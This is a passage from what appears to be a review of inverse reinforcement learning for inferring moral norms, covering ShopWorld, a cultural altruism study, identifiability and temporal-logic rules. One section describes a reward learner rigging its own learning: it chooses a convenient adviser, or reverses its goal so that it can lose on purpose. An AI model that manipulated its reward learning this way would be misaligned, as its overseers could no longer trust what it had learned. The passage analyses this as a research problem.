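Maximising looks better here because the two thefts were wrong and the majority was honest. But the same rule removes minority behaviour that is right. If the two shoppers who left without paying had been managers entitled to take the trinket, and no feature recorded this, a maximising agent that served a manager would still pay every time. The agent also ignores the size of the majority. With 51 buyers and 49 thieves, the gap is only 0.04, yet the agent always pays. If two buyers become thieves, it always steals.

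The method also reports a single best estimate without showing how much evidence supports it. A record of 980 buyers and 20 thieves gives the same 3.9 as a record of 98 and 2, although the larger record is more reliable. If 2 per cent of a large population steals, one random group of 100 might contain a single thief, giving a gap of 4.6, and another might contain five, giving 2.9. About 13 per cent of such groups would contain no thieves. For those groups, the gap would grow with every update and never settle, unless the operator stopped early or penalised large weights. Bayesian IRL expresses this uncertainty by assigning a probability to every possible reward function, but Gleave and Toyer note that researchers had made it work only in fairly simple environments.

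### Altruism in a cooking game

In a weighted sum, each feature has the same effect on the reward whatever the other features are. For example, sharing food could not count for more when the other person is far from the store. The "deep" version of maximum-entropy IRL removes this restriction by using a neural network to calculate the reward from the features. The learner compares how often the demonstrators and the policy visit each state, and uses the differences to adjust the network.

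Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this version in *Culturally-attuned AI* to learn altruism from people. They argue that no single moral code would suit every culture, so an AI system should learn the values of the community around it, as a child does. To test the idea, they recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

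The participants played a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs work on separate sides of a kitchen, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef ten points. The chef on the right has a longer walk to the onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides, but this takes time away from making their own soups. Each participant played the first and third rounds on the left and the second on the right. The other chef was always a computer program, though the participants did not know this. When the program played on the right, it called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

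In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for every soup they delivered, and Latino participants shared 0.24, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). In the second round, the program helped half of the participants, chosen at random. Those participants roughly doubled their sharing in the third round, while the others hardly changed theirs.

Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents on the first round only. They cut the recordings into traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it on the bridge or in the pot. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 (16 per cent) were altruistic. They trained one reward network on the Latino participants' traces and another on the White participants' traces. For comparison, they trained a third on only the altruistic traces and a fourth on only the non-altruistic ones.

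The network received 18 numbers describing the situation:

| Information | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Player's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the player is facing | 4 |
| Player's place on the shortest path to the stove, when carrying an onion | 4 |
| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether the player has an onion | 1 |
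| Whether the other chef has an onion | 1 |

To compare the four networks, the researchers calculated a "sharing ratio" for each, which is the average reward per step along a path that ends in sharing divided by the same average for a path that ends in cooking. The Latino network had a higher ratio than the White network, and both ratios lay between those of the two comparison networks. Both groups' networks gave a high reward to having onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The Latino network gave more reward than the White one to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef having an onion.

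They then tested the two networks, without further training, in six rearranged kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of these, more in two and about the same in one. The Latino network had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

The last test used a different task, in which an agent with some money either keeps its balance or gives one unit to a poorer agent at each of 100 time steps. Both agents spend one or two units per step. The richer agent's income averages 1.25 units per step, barely more than its average spending of 1.2, while the poorer agent's income averages 0.25. The richer agent receives a reward of 1 at each step if it has money, a smaller reward if the other agent has money, and a penalty of 1 when its own balance reaches zero. The smaller reward, which came from the cooking game, was 0.27 for the agent based on Latino participants and 0.08 for the one based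 on White participants.

Oliveira and colleagues used Q-learning to find a policy for each reward. The agent with a weight of 0.27 donated more often than the one with 0.08. Both gave more when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. The result held when they doubled the length of the task or changed the pattern of expenses.

### How much the agents learned about altruism

The experiment used real people, which is unusual in this field, and the first-round difference between the groups also appeared in the inferred rewards. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, presented the work as the first demonstration that AI agents could potentially keep learning values from people while interacting with them. The published version describes it as a proof of concept, which is a better description because the agents learned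 only once, from a fixed set of recordings.

The researchers chose the 18 inputs by hand and adjusted them based on training results. Two of the inputs, an onion on the bridge and an onion in the other chef's hands, nearly define helping in this game. The researchers also cut the recordings down to the part where they expected the groups to differ. The networks therefore learned how strongly each group favoured helping, which the researchers had already picked out as the morally interesting part of the game.

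The inputs also do not record whether the other chef has helped before. In the third round, whether people had received help made a large difference to what they did, so their altruism was partly a way of returning favours. A network with these 18 inputs could not represent that, even if its training data had included the third round. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) found that a similar omission led a simulated care robot to take the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps, because its state did not record the patient's latest wishes.

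The transfer to new kitchens is the best evidence that IRL added something. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained to copy each group would also reproduce its average behaviour in the original kitchen. They say a reward carries over to new situations, the usual advantage claimed for IRL, but they report no results for a copying agent in the new kitchens. The sharing ratio compares rewards, not the number of onions an agent shares. Only 16 per cent of the traces ended in sharing, so if the pot and the bridge were the only features, an agent that maximised its reward would never share, just as the maximising agent in ShopWorld never steals. A group can have the higher sharing ratio while its agent still cooks nearly every onion.

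The donation task depended more on the researchers' own choices. They matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". The second match is debatable, because "agent has onion" was also among the inputs and looks closer. They left out the onion on the bridge, which had also distinguished the groups. Once they had set the two weights at 0.27 and 0.08, the agent with more to gain from the other having money unsurprisingly gave more away. The test shows that Q-learning can turn a larger weight into more giving, but not that the cooking game revealed how either group treats people who need money.

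No participants played the donation game, so their choices could not be compared with the AI's. Oliveira and colleagues propose this comparison as a future test, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. Research they cite gives some reason to expect a mismatch. Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a change of description can alter generosity within one game, a weight inferred from how people share onions may be a poor guide to how they give money.

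Participants in the cooking game received two dollars for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so they lost only points by helping. Oliveira and colleagues accept that paying participants by results might have changed the difference between the groups.

Gender also complicates the comparison, because women made up 77.9 per cent of the White group but only 51.8 per cent of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. In the paper's supplement, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had twice as large an effect as cultural group. When they controlled for gender, age and politics, Latino participants still helped significantly more. But they trained the networks on the raw traces, without this adjustment, so the "White" network also reflects a mostly female sample. If the two effects simply add up, and "twice" refers to onions per soup, the difference in gender balance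 would account for at least a third of the gap between 0.14 and 0.24.

Individuals within each group also varied far more than the group averages did. The standard deviations were 0.21 for White participants and 0.28 for Latino participants, both more than twice the difference between the averages. Many White participants must have shared more than many Latino participants. An agent that inferred someone's generosity from their ethnicity would often be wrong, and people might reasonably object to the inference even when it was right.

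### Learning what values mean and how agents weigh them

The cooking experiment yields a reward for onions in various places, which a person has to interpret as altruism. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to make the values explicit in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. The system learns what each value means in a given setting, which they call its grounding, and then how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

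Their own example is a choice between two routes. Each route has a score for efficiency, based on travel time, and one for sustainability, based on fuel. For an agent that considers efficiency twice as important, the scores are:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The agent cares most about time, and the route through the city centre is faster, but the agent takes the motorway because the fuel saved outweighs the time lost. To predict this, the system must know how much better each route is on each value, not just which is better.

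Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn the groundings from rated comparisons. For each pair of recorded routes and each value, the system receives a number y between 0 and 1. A y of 0.5 means the routes serve the value equally well, and a y near 1 means the first serves it much better. They calculate y with the Bradley–Terry formula, but treat it as an exact measure of the difference instead of a probability. They prove that the learned scores for these routes are correct, up to a constant that does not affect any comparison, if the comparisons link all the routes together and the network can represent the true scores and fits the comparisons perfectly.

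The second stage uses maximum-entropy IRL. The reward is a weighted sum of the learned scores, so the algorithm only has to find one weight for each value. It adjusts the weights until its policy takes each action in each state as often as the observed agent does.

The first of two tests simulated a fire in a tall building. Its values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving as many lives as possible even in hard conditions. Evacuating people always serves proximity, but it may be unprofessional when the fire is fierce and the firefighter knows little about the building. The environment had 1,200 states, and the simulated firefighters sampled their actions from soft policies. After training on 10,000 rated pairs, the learned groundings ranked about 99 per cent of new pairs correctly. The second stage then recovered the weights almost exactly,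 inferring 0.601 and 0.401 for a firefighter who gave 0.6 to professionalism and 0.4 to proximity.

The second test, Roadworld, used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The simulated drivers always took the best route by their own weights. The learned groundings ranked every pair correctly, but this was an easy test, because the network's three inputs were the fuel, comfort and time figures that defined the values. The second stage reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, yet it did not always recover their weights:

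| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability, but the inferred weight for it is 0.15. Fast roads in Roadworld tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver concerned about fuel often choose the same route. Different weights can therefore explain the same behaviour.

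The error is harmless as long as speed and fuel economy go together. Suppose that a new road saves one unit of time but uses four extra units of fuel, with no change in comfort. The road is an improvement of 0.67 under the driver's true weights, but its value is 0.45 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.15 under the inferred weights, so a system acting for this driver would avoid it. Because the weights are explicit, an operator may also be tempted to read them as a description of the driver's character, which would be a mistake.

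No people took part in either test. The ratings came from the true scores, so they had none of the inconsistency of human ratings. Real experts would need a great deal of time to rate 10,000 pairs, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest instead asking people to rate each sequence on a simple scale and calculating y from those ratings. The second stage had an even greater advantage, because the researchers used each agent's known policy to calculate how often it took each action, rather than estimating this from a limited set of recordings. The near-perfect results therefore show that the algorithm works when it has complete information about agents that fit its assumptions. The researchers have tried a similar method on real data, but only for single decisions, not sequences of actions.

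Those assumptions are strong. The model assumes that agents act on their values first and consider their own needs and goals only to break ties. It also assumes that they add up their values with fixed weights, so it does not fit a driver who favours efficiency on the motorway and sustainability in a crowded neighbourhood. Everyone must also agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the work. In a society divided between the two, the first stage has no single meaning to learn.

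## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about a norm

Drivers in Roadworld often chose the same route for different reasons, so a route alone could not show why a driver chose it. This problem is more serious for moral norms, because people often have a selfish reason to do what a norm requires. Recording more of the same behaviour does not solve it.

### Honest shoppers and fearful shoppers

When the shop in ShopWorld catches half of all thieves (p = 0.5), buying the trinket returns 30 and stealing it returns 10 on average. A fearful shopper, who cares only about money and arrest, therefore pays. An honest shopper gives no weight to arrest but loses 50 by stealing, whether or not the shop notices, so stealing returns 60 − 50 = 10.

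| | Buying | Stealing when p = 0.5 | Stealing when p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful shopper | 30 | 10 | 55 |
| Honest shopper | 30 | 10 | 10 |

While p is 0.5, the two shoppers expect the same reward from each choice, so they behave identically, even if both sometimes make mistakes. Even a million recordings from this shop would not show which kind of shopper made them. If the cameras break and p falls to 0.05, the fearful shopper starts stealing while the honest one keeps paying. An agent trained in the guarded shop could have inferred either reward, and the operator might not find out which until they move the agent to an unguarded shop.

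### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and called the existence of so many "degeneracy". It proposed choosing a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. In the guarded shop, buying beats stealing by 20 for both shoppers, so this rule favours neither explanation.

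Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) later described more exactly which rewards a learner can confuse, even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One source of confusion is what they call S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. The two shoppers differ in this way when p is 0.5. The fearful one gets 60 for an undetected theft and −40 for a detected one, which average 10, while the honest one gets 10 in both cases.

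Another source is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ (capital phi) assigns a number to each state. Suppose Φ is 10 when the shopper is holding an unpaid trinket and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1. The shopper gains 10 by picking the trinket up and loses 10 by buying it, putting it down or walking out with it. The total is the same as before, so a learner could conclude that people enjoy handling trinkets, and no recording would contradict it. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when these two changes, together with multiplication by a positive number, can turn one reward into the other.

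For demonstrators who fit the maximum-causal-entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that produces an observed policy π:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) over the possible next states)

The number λ (lambda) sets how random the behaviour is. Since v can assign any number to each state, an environment with n states leaves n numbers undetermined.

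These free numbers matter for ethics because they determine whether the learner attributes a choice to the act or to its later consequences. Suppose 98 per cent of people pay at a shop they visit repeatedly, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. As before, the gap between buying and stealing is 3.89. If v is the same after both actions, the whole gap is an immediate dislike of theft. But if being a customer in good standing is worth 4.32 more in future than being a known thief, the discounted difference, 0.9 × 4.32 = 3.89, accounts for the entire gap, and the shopper need not object to theft at all.

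Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A robot that will only work in the guarded shop can use either shopper's reward. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the transition probabilities change at all, the standard models no longer guarantee that an inferred reward leads to good behaviour. On their scale from 0 to 1, the distance between two rewards that fit the same data can be 1 in the new environment, however small the change.

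This can happen with a third shopper, who gets a thrill worth 4,950 from stealing but loses 10,000 if the shop notices. When p is 0.5, stealing returns 60 + 4,950 − 5,000 = 10, as it does for the other two. When p is 0.49, it returns 110, and the shopper steals. Such a person is hardly believable, but the theorem concerns what a learner can guarantee, which is less than what it will usually achieve. An operator can exclude this shopper by limiting the weights to plausible sizes, but no such limit excludes the fearful shopper, because fear of arrest is an ordinary motive.

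### Watching people in different conditions

Watching people in more than one shop can help. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities, or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour.

In ShopWorld, let h be the penalty a shopper attaches to stealing itself, c the penalty of capture, and p the probability of capture. The expected penalty for theft is then h + pc. Suppose a learner estimates from how often people steal that this penalty is 50 in a shop where p is 0.5 and 5 in a shop where p is 0.05. Then c = (50 − 5) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 100 and h = 0, so these shoppers are fearful. If the expected penalty is 50 in both shops, then c = 0 and h = 50, so the shoppers are honest.

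The two shops' chances of catching thieves need to differ substantially. If the second shop caught 45 per cent of thieves instead of 5 per cent, an error of 1 in the estimated difference between the two costs would change c by 20. With the original pair of shops, it would change c by only 2.2. The method also requires the shoppers in both places to have the same values and to know their chances of being caught. People who haven't noticed that the cameras are broken will keep behaving as if p were 0.5, and the learner will attribute their restraint to honesty.

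*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) extends the idea to a long series of tasks. It divides a person's reward into two parts. The learner knows the first part, which is specific to a task such as parking a car. The learner has to infer the second part, which is the same in every task and includes the person's concern for health, money, and moral and legal principles.

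If the learner can design the tasks, it can estimate the person's unknown rewards quickly. In each state, the person chooses between staying there and moving to a reference state worth zero. The learner offers a task reward for staying, then lowers it next time if the person stayed and raises it if they moved. Each demonstration halves the range in which the unknown reward can lie. If all the unknown rewards are between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate each one to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration shows the person's choice in all of them.

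If the tasks arrive in an order the learner cannot control, it proposes a policy for each one. The person gives a demonstration only when the proposal is noticeably worse than what they would have done. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of such mistakes has a limit, however many tasks there are, and that this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown weights.

Repeated IRL addresses the mathematical ambiguity well, but it is awkward to use for moral norms. To separate honest shoppers from fearful ones, the operator has to create situations in which people could profit from theft without being punished, and then see who steals. No finite weight describes someone who would refuse to steal whatever the gain, so the estimate for that person ends up at the edge of the permitted range. When the operator does not control the tasks, a stolen trinket and a badly parked car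 each count as one mistake towards the limit on mistakes. The proofs also assume that people act optimally, so they treat anyone who gives way to temptation as having preferred to steal.

### Values and mistakes

If people sometimes fail to act on their values, a learner has to infer both the values and the failures. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. They prove that any reward can explain any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

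Here are four explanations of a shopper who always pays:

| What the shopper values | How the shopper acts |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Sensibly, in line with that value |
| Nothing | Pays regardless |
| Whatever the shopper happens to do at each moment | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Dishonesty | Always does the opposite of what would serve that value |

Watching the shopper in other shops does not help, because each explanation can be extended to whatever the shopper does there.

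Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that preferring the simplest favours the wrong ones. The programs for the second and third explanations are little longer than a description of the behaviour. The program for the fourth is only two minus signs longer than the program for the first. A realistic explanation takes a much longer program, because human biases are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how people plan would have to include the size of each such effect.

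Armstrong and Mindermann connect this result with the is-ought gap. Unlike Kim and colleagues' objection, the result is about evidence, so it applies even to an operator who only wants to know what someone values. However, the claim that realistic explanations are more complex is their conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments, and the length of a program depends on the language it is written in.

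Armstrong and Mindermann also offer the best reply, which is to build some normative assumptions into the learner. These are assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. People must share some of them, because they constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree. Even the modest assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the shopper who values dishonesty and always fails to achieve it.

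A shopper who steals a trinket and regrets it the next day may have acted on their real values or may have had a lapse. Deciding between these explanations requires a strong assumption about how lapses occur. Maximum-entropy IRL treats all lapses as random, so if the shopper steals every Friday, it will infer a taste for theft. That may be wrong, since people repeatedly break norms they sincerely accept.

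### When the model of human choice is wrong

Since some assumption about human choice is unavoidable, it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward misleads. Skalse and Abate examine the three models of choice that most IRL methods use. In the optimality model, people always take a best action. In the Boltzmann model, they rate each action by the best outcome that could follow it and choose higher-rated actions more often. The third model is maximum causal entropy.

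| Assumed model | Errors in the model that still leave all policies correctly ranked |
|---|---|
| Optimality | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong level of randomness |

Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model tolerates a wider range of behaviour if the operator only needs the reward to identify the best policies. It then works for any population that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This includes a mostly honest population whose occasional lapses follow almost any pattern, but not situations in which most people give in to temptation.

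None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the transition probabilities or the discount. In ShopWorld, such an error can make honest people look fearful. Suppose that shoppers lose 50 by stealing and another 100 if caught, in a shop that catches 5 per cent of thieves. They behave as if stealing carried a loss of 50 + 5 = 55. A learner that is given the correct loss from capture but a catch rate of 50 per cent will attribute 50 of this to fear and only 5 to honesty. An agent that used the inferred reward in the same shop would get 60 − 5 − 5 = 50 from stealing and 30 from buying, so it would steal even though the reward was learned from honest people.

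That is a large error in p, and an error of one percentage point would change the estimate of honesty by only 1. The theorems again describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward but better models reduced them, so improving the models is worthwhile. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have found that neither is true. Researchers have built models of how people actually discount the future and respond to risk. They have also tried to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report that this has proved difficult in practice.

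### Norms about what happened before

Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, the learner may be unable to express the norm. Arnold and colleagues show this with an abstract example of three states. It is easier to follow if the states are a kitchen, a corridor and a hospital ward, and the agent is a robot that delivers meals. From the kitchen or the ward, the robot can only enter the corridor. From the corridor, it can go either way. There are two norms:

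- After leaving the kitchen, the robot must enter the corridor and then go to the ward.
- After leaving the ward, the robot must enter the corridor and then must not go back to the ward.

A demonstrator who follows both norms goes back and forth between the kitchen and the ward. IRL looks for a reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. Any such reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But the right action in the corridor depends on where the robot has come from. If it always turns towards the ward, it goes the right way when it comes from the kitchen but the wrong way when it comes from the ward.

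Arnold and colleagues conclude that any such policy breaks the norms half the time. This is true over the demonstrator's visits to the corridor, which alternate between the two directions. A robot acting alone would do worse, because after its first delivery it would keep returning to the ward and break the second norm every time. A robot that turned either way at random with equal probability would break a norm on half of its visits, which is the best a robot without memory can do.

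The reply is to give the robot a memory of where it has been. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting". The corridor becomes two states, one for a robot that has come from the kitchen and one for a robot that has come from the ward. Each state then has a single right action, which ordinary IRL can learn. ShopWorld's designers made the same kind of split by recording whether the agent has paid, and they did so because they already had the norm against theft in mind.

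Each yes-or-no fact about the past that the state records can double the number of states, so ten facts can multiply it by 1,024. If the state recorded everything that had ever happened, the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the past matter, and Arnold and colleagues doubt that IRL can do this by itself. The decision is easy for a familiar norm such as payment, but if the operator has not thought of a norm, the learner may lack the fact it needs, as Kasenberg and colleagues' care robot did. Norms that depend on past events can also be written in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events.

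### Forbidden acts and hidden reasons

To explain the limits of learning by trial and error, Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot should not have to stab someone to learn that stabbing is wrong. They argue that norms exist partly so that people do not need to experience forbidden acts. Learning from observation has a similar problem, because well-behaved demonstrators never stab anyone.

The absence of an action is still some evidence, and maximum-entropy IRL uses that evidence when it matches feature counts. But people avoid actions for many reasons. If no shopper in the recordings attacks the cashier or leaves through the window, the learner may give both actions low weights, with nothing to show that the first is a serious crime and the second is merely inconvenient.

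Arnold and colleagues add that moral judgement depends on intentions, reasons and what someone would have done in other circumstances. In their example, a person opening a fire hydrant may be putting out a fire or cooling children in a heatwave, and the second use may be forbidden because of a drought. Different actions can also follow the same norm, as when one person helps a patient in pain by calling a nurse and another does so by holding the patient's hand.

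IRL does better here than direct copying because the reward it infers is at least a hypothesis about why someone acted. That reward can also be used to predict what the person would do in other circumstances, such as in a shop with broken cameras. But the prediction will be wrong if the learner has mistaken a fearful shopper for an honest one, and a list of reward weights explains little to someone who asks the robot why it acted.

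### Asking people

Asking people which outcome they prefer can reveal motives that their behaviour doesn't. Suppose a shopper watches two recordings, one of a purchase and one of an undetected theft, and says which is better. The fearful shopper prefers the theft, valuing it at 60 and the purchase at 30. The honest shopper prefers the purchase, valuing it at 30 and the theft at 10. Because the question removes the risk of capture, one truthful answer distinguishes the two shoppers, which no number of recordings of them in the guarded shop could do.

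The answer may not be truthful, since a fearful shopper has good reason to claim to be honest. People also don't always have settled answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

Another problem is that a system that asks questions while it is already pursuing a reward can choose whom to ask so that the answer brings it more reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem using the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker would bring the child a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the child wants the highest reward and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child will choose the answer by asking the mother, and will learn nothing from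 it. Similarly, a shop robot that earned more reward by taking goods, and could choose its own advisers, would have an incentive to consult a thief.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward it expects to learn. They call a process uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter standard, under which the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot affect.

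A game of chess shows why the stricter standard is necessary. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it earns its reward when the other side wins. The two possible rewards remain equally likely, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will still reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues describe a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The shop robot's operator could take a simple precaution by deciding in advance whom the robot asks.

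### Care as a sign of danger

People also reveal something about events they avoid by how carefully they avoid them. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) tested this in a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side. At each step, the player chooses a direction and a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and otherwise the player moves in a random direction. Each extra level of care halves the chance of a random move and adds the same amount to the penalty for moving.

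A learner can therefore use the chosen level to estimate roughly how bad a fall would be, even if nobody falls. In the simple case where every slip ends over the cliff, a player who chooses level 3 is treating a fall as 8 to 16 times as bad as one extra level of care, and a player who chooses level 10 is treating it as 1,024 to 2,048 times as bad.

Hanslope and Aitchison first used a maximum-entropy method without levels of care, which greatly underestimated the penalty for falling even with 10,000 simulated runs. With 14 levels of care, 100 runs by a simulated expert were enough to show that the penalty was severe. One of the two researchers then played ten games. The rewards inferred from those games varied considerably, but they also showed that falling was very bad.

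This is a promising result from a very small test. The only human player was a researcher who knew the purpose of the experiment, and the game recorded the level of care directly. In a real workplace, a system would have to infer care from something like the speed of a person's movements. The baseline also differed in more than one way, because its moves always went as intended. In the test with the simulated expert, the researchers capped rewards at 1,000, which partly determined the size of the inferred penalty.

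A robot working near people could find their carefulness useful as evidence of which accidents would be serious. Carefulness is weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because people try to avoid harm to themselves as well as to others. In ShopWorld, for example, the most careful person near the exit might be the thief, who is trying not to get caught.

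## Learning norms as explicit rules and limits

Because reward weights explain little, researchers have tried to infer norms in more readable forms from the same kind of recordings. Some methods produce rules in temporal logic, some learn a separate reward for each norm, and some identify actions that demonstrators refuse to take even when those actions would increase their reward. All of these methods require more information from the operator than ordinary IRL does.

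### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines named facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), and adds four operators for time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step until then |

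In this notation, ShopWorld's norm against theft is G((holding and not paid) → not X outside). This means that whenever the agent holds a trinket it has not paid for, it will not be outside at the next step.

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer temporal logic formulas from demonstrations. Their method needs no reward function, but the operator must supply the transition probabilities and a labelling function for the facts that may appear in a formula.

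Their household example is a robot vacuum cleaner that starts with five units of dirt on the floor and three units of charge. Each step of vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses one unit of charge. The robot can also dock, wait while it charges, and undock. Its norm is G((X vacuum) U clean), or "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". It can't follow this norm exactly, because the battery would run out with two units of dirt left. So the demonstrator vacuums twice, recharges, vacuums twice more and recharges again.

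Kasenberg and Scheutz use a violation cost to measure how well a formula fits such a recording. The cost is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted so that the remaining steps satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Docking, waiting and undocking take six steps in the recording, so they add 6 to the cost before discounting. A robot that ran its battery flat would break the norm forever, so its violation cost would be much higher.

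A formula's score is the demonstrator's violation cost minus that of a robot that acts at random. A low score means the demonstrator follows the formula much better than chance. A formula that is always true scores zero, because random behaviour satisfies it too. The method also prefers formulas with fewer symbols. It searches by genetic programming, which starts with 100 formulas and recombines and alters the better ones over 50 generations. At the end it keeps the formulas that no other formula beats on both score and length.

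| Formula | Meaning | Score | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| G clean | The room is always clean | −72.74 | 2 |
| G F clean | At every moment, the room is clean or will be | −75.16 | 3 |
| G((X vacuum) U clean) | Keep vacuuming until the room is clean | −75.11 | 5 |

The search returned the first two formulas in all 20 runs. It never returned the third, which is the norm the demonstrator was following, because the second is shorter and fits slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same actions. The actions are the same while the robot is alone, but if a person sometimes cleaned the room, a robot following G F clean could leave the work to them, whereas the original norm would oblige it to vacuum. Inferring readable rules from behaviour is therefore as open to this kind of ambiguity as inferring rewards.

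A second test addresses the objection that behaviour does not show what someone was trying to do. The agent can try to reach a good state, but each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of success. When the search scored formulas by the states the agent reached, 18 of 20 runs returned a formula that nothing can satisfy. When it scored them by the agent's actions, all 20 runs found the right norm, which was to be in the good state.

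The method is slow. The cleaning problem has only 77 states, yet the action-based search took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it "certainly intractable" for much larger problems, and acknowledge that IRL could learn both of their examples, probably faster.

The advantage over IRL should appear with norms that depend on past events. To plan with a formula, the robot runs the MDP alongside a small state machine that tracks exactly as much history as the formula requires, so the operator does not have to split the states by hand. Kasenberg and colleagues write the care robot's norm as a formula that requires care from when the patient consents until they withdraw consent, and then forbids it until they consent again. But they did not run the search on this norm. They expect it to take a long time, since the formula has 15 symbols and the number of possible formulas grows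 exponentially with length. The search would also still depend on a labelling function that recognises consent.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the method on agents that had no norms. In each of 50 trials, an agent moved around a four-by-four grid to maximise randomly chosen rewards. In many trials, a second agent following the inferred norms earned about as much reward as the first. They see this as a sign that looking for norms is a useful way to predict behaviour, whatever drives it. The result also warns operators that the method will report a norm whether or not the demonstrator has one.

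As a remedy, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that future work ask the demonstrator to act in new situations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) is about choosing questions that distinguish between candidate formulas. A useful question for the cleaning robot would be what to do when someone else is about to clean the room.

### Ranking norms that conflict

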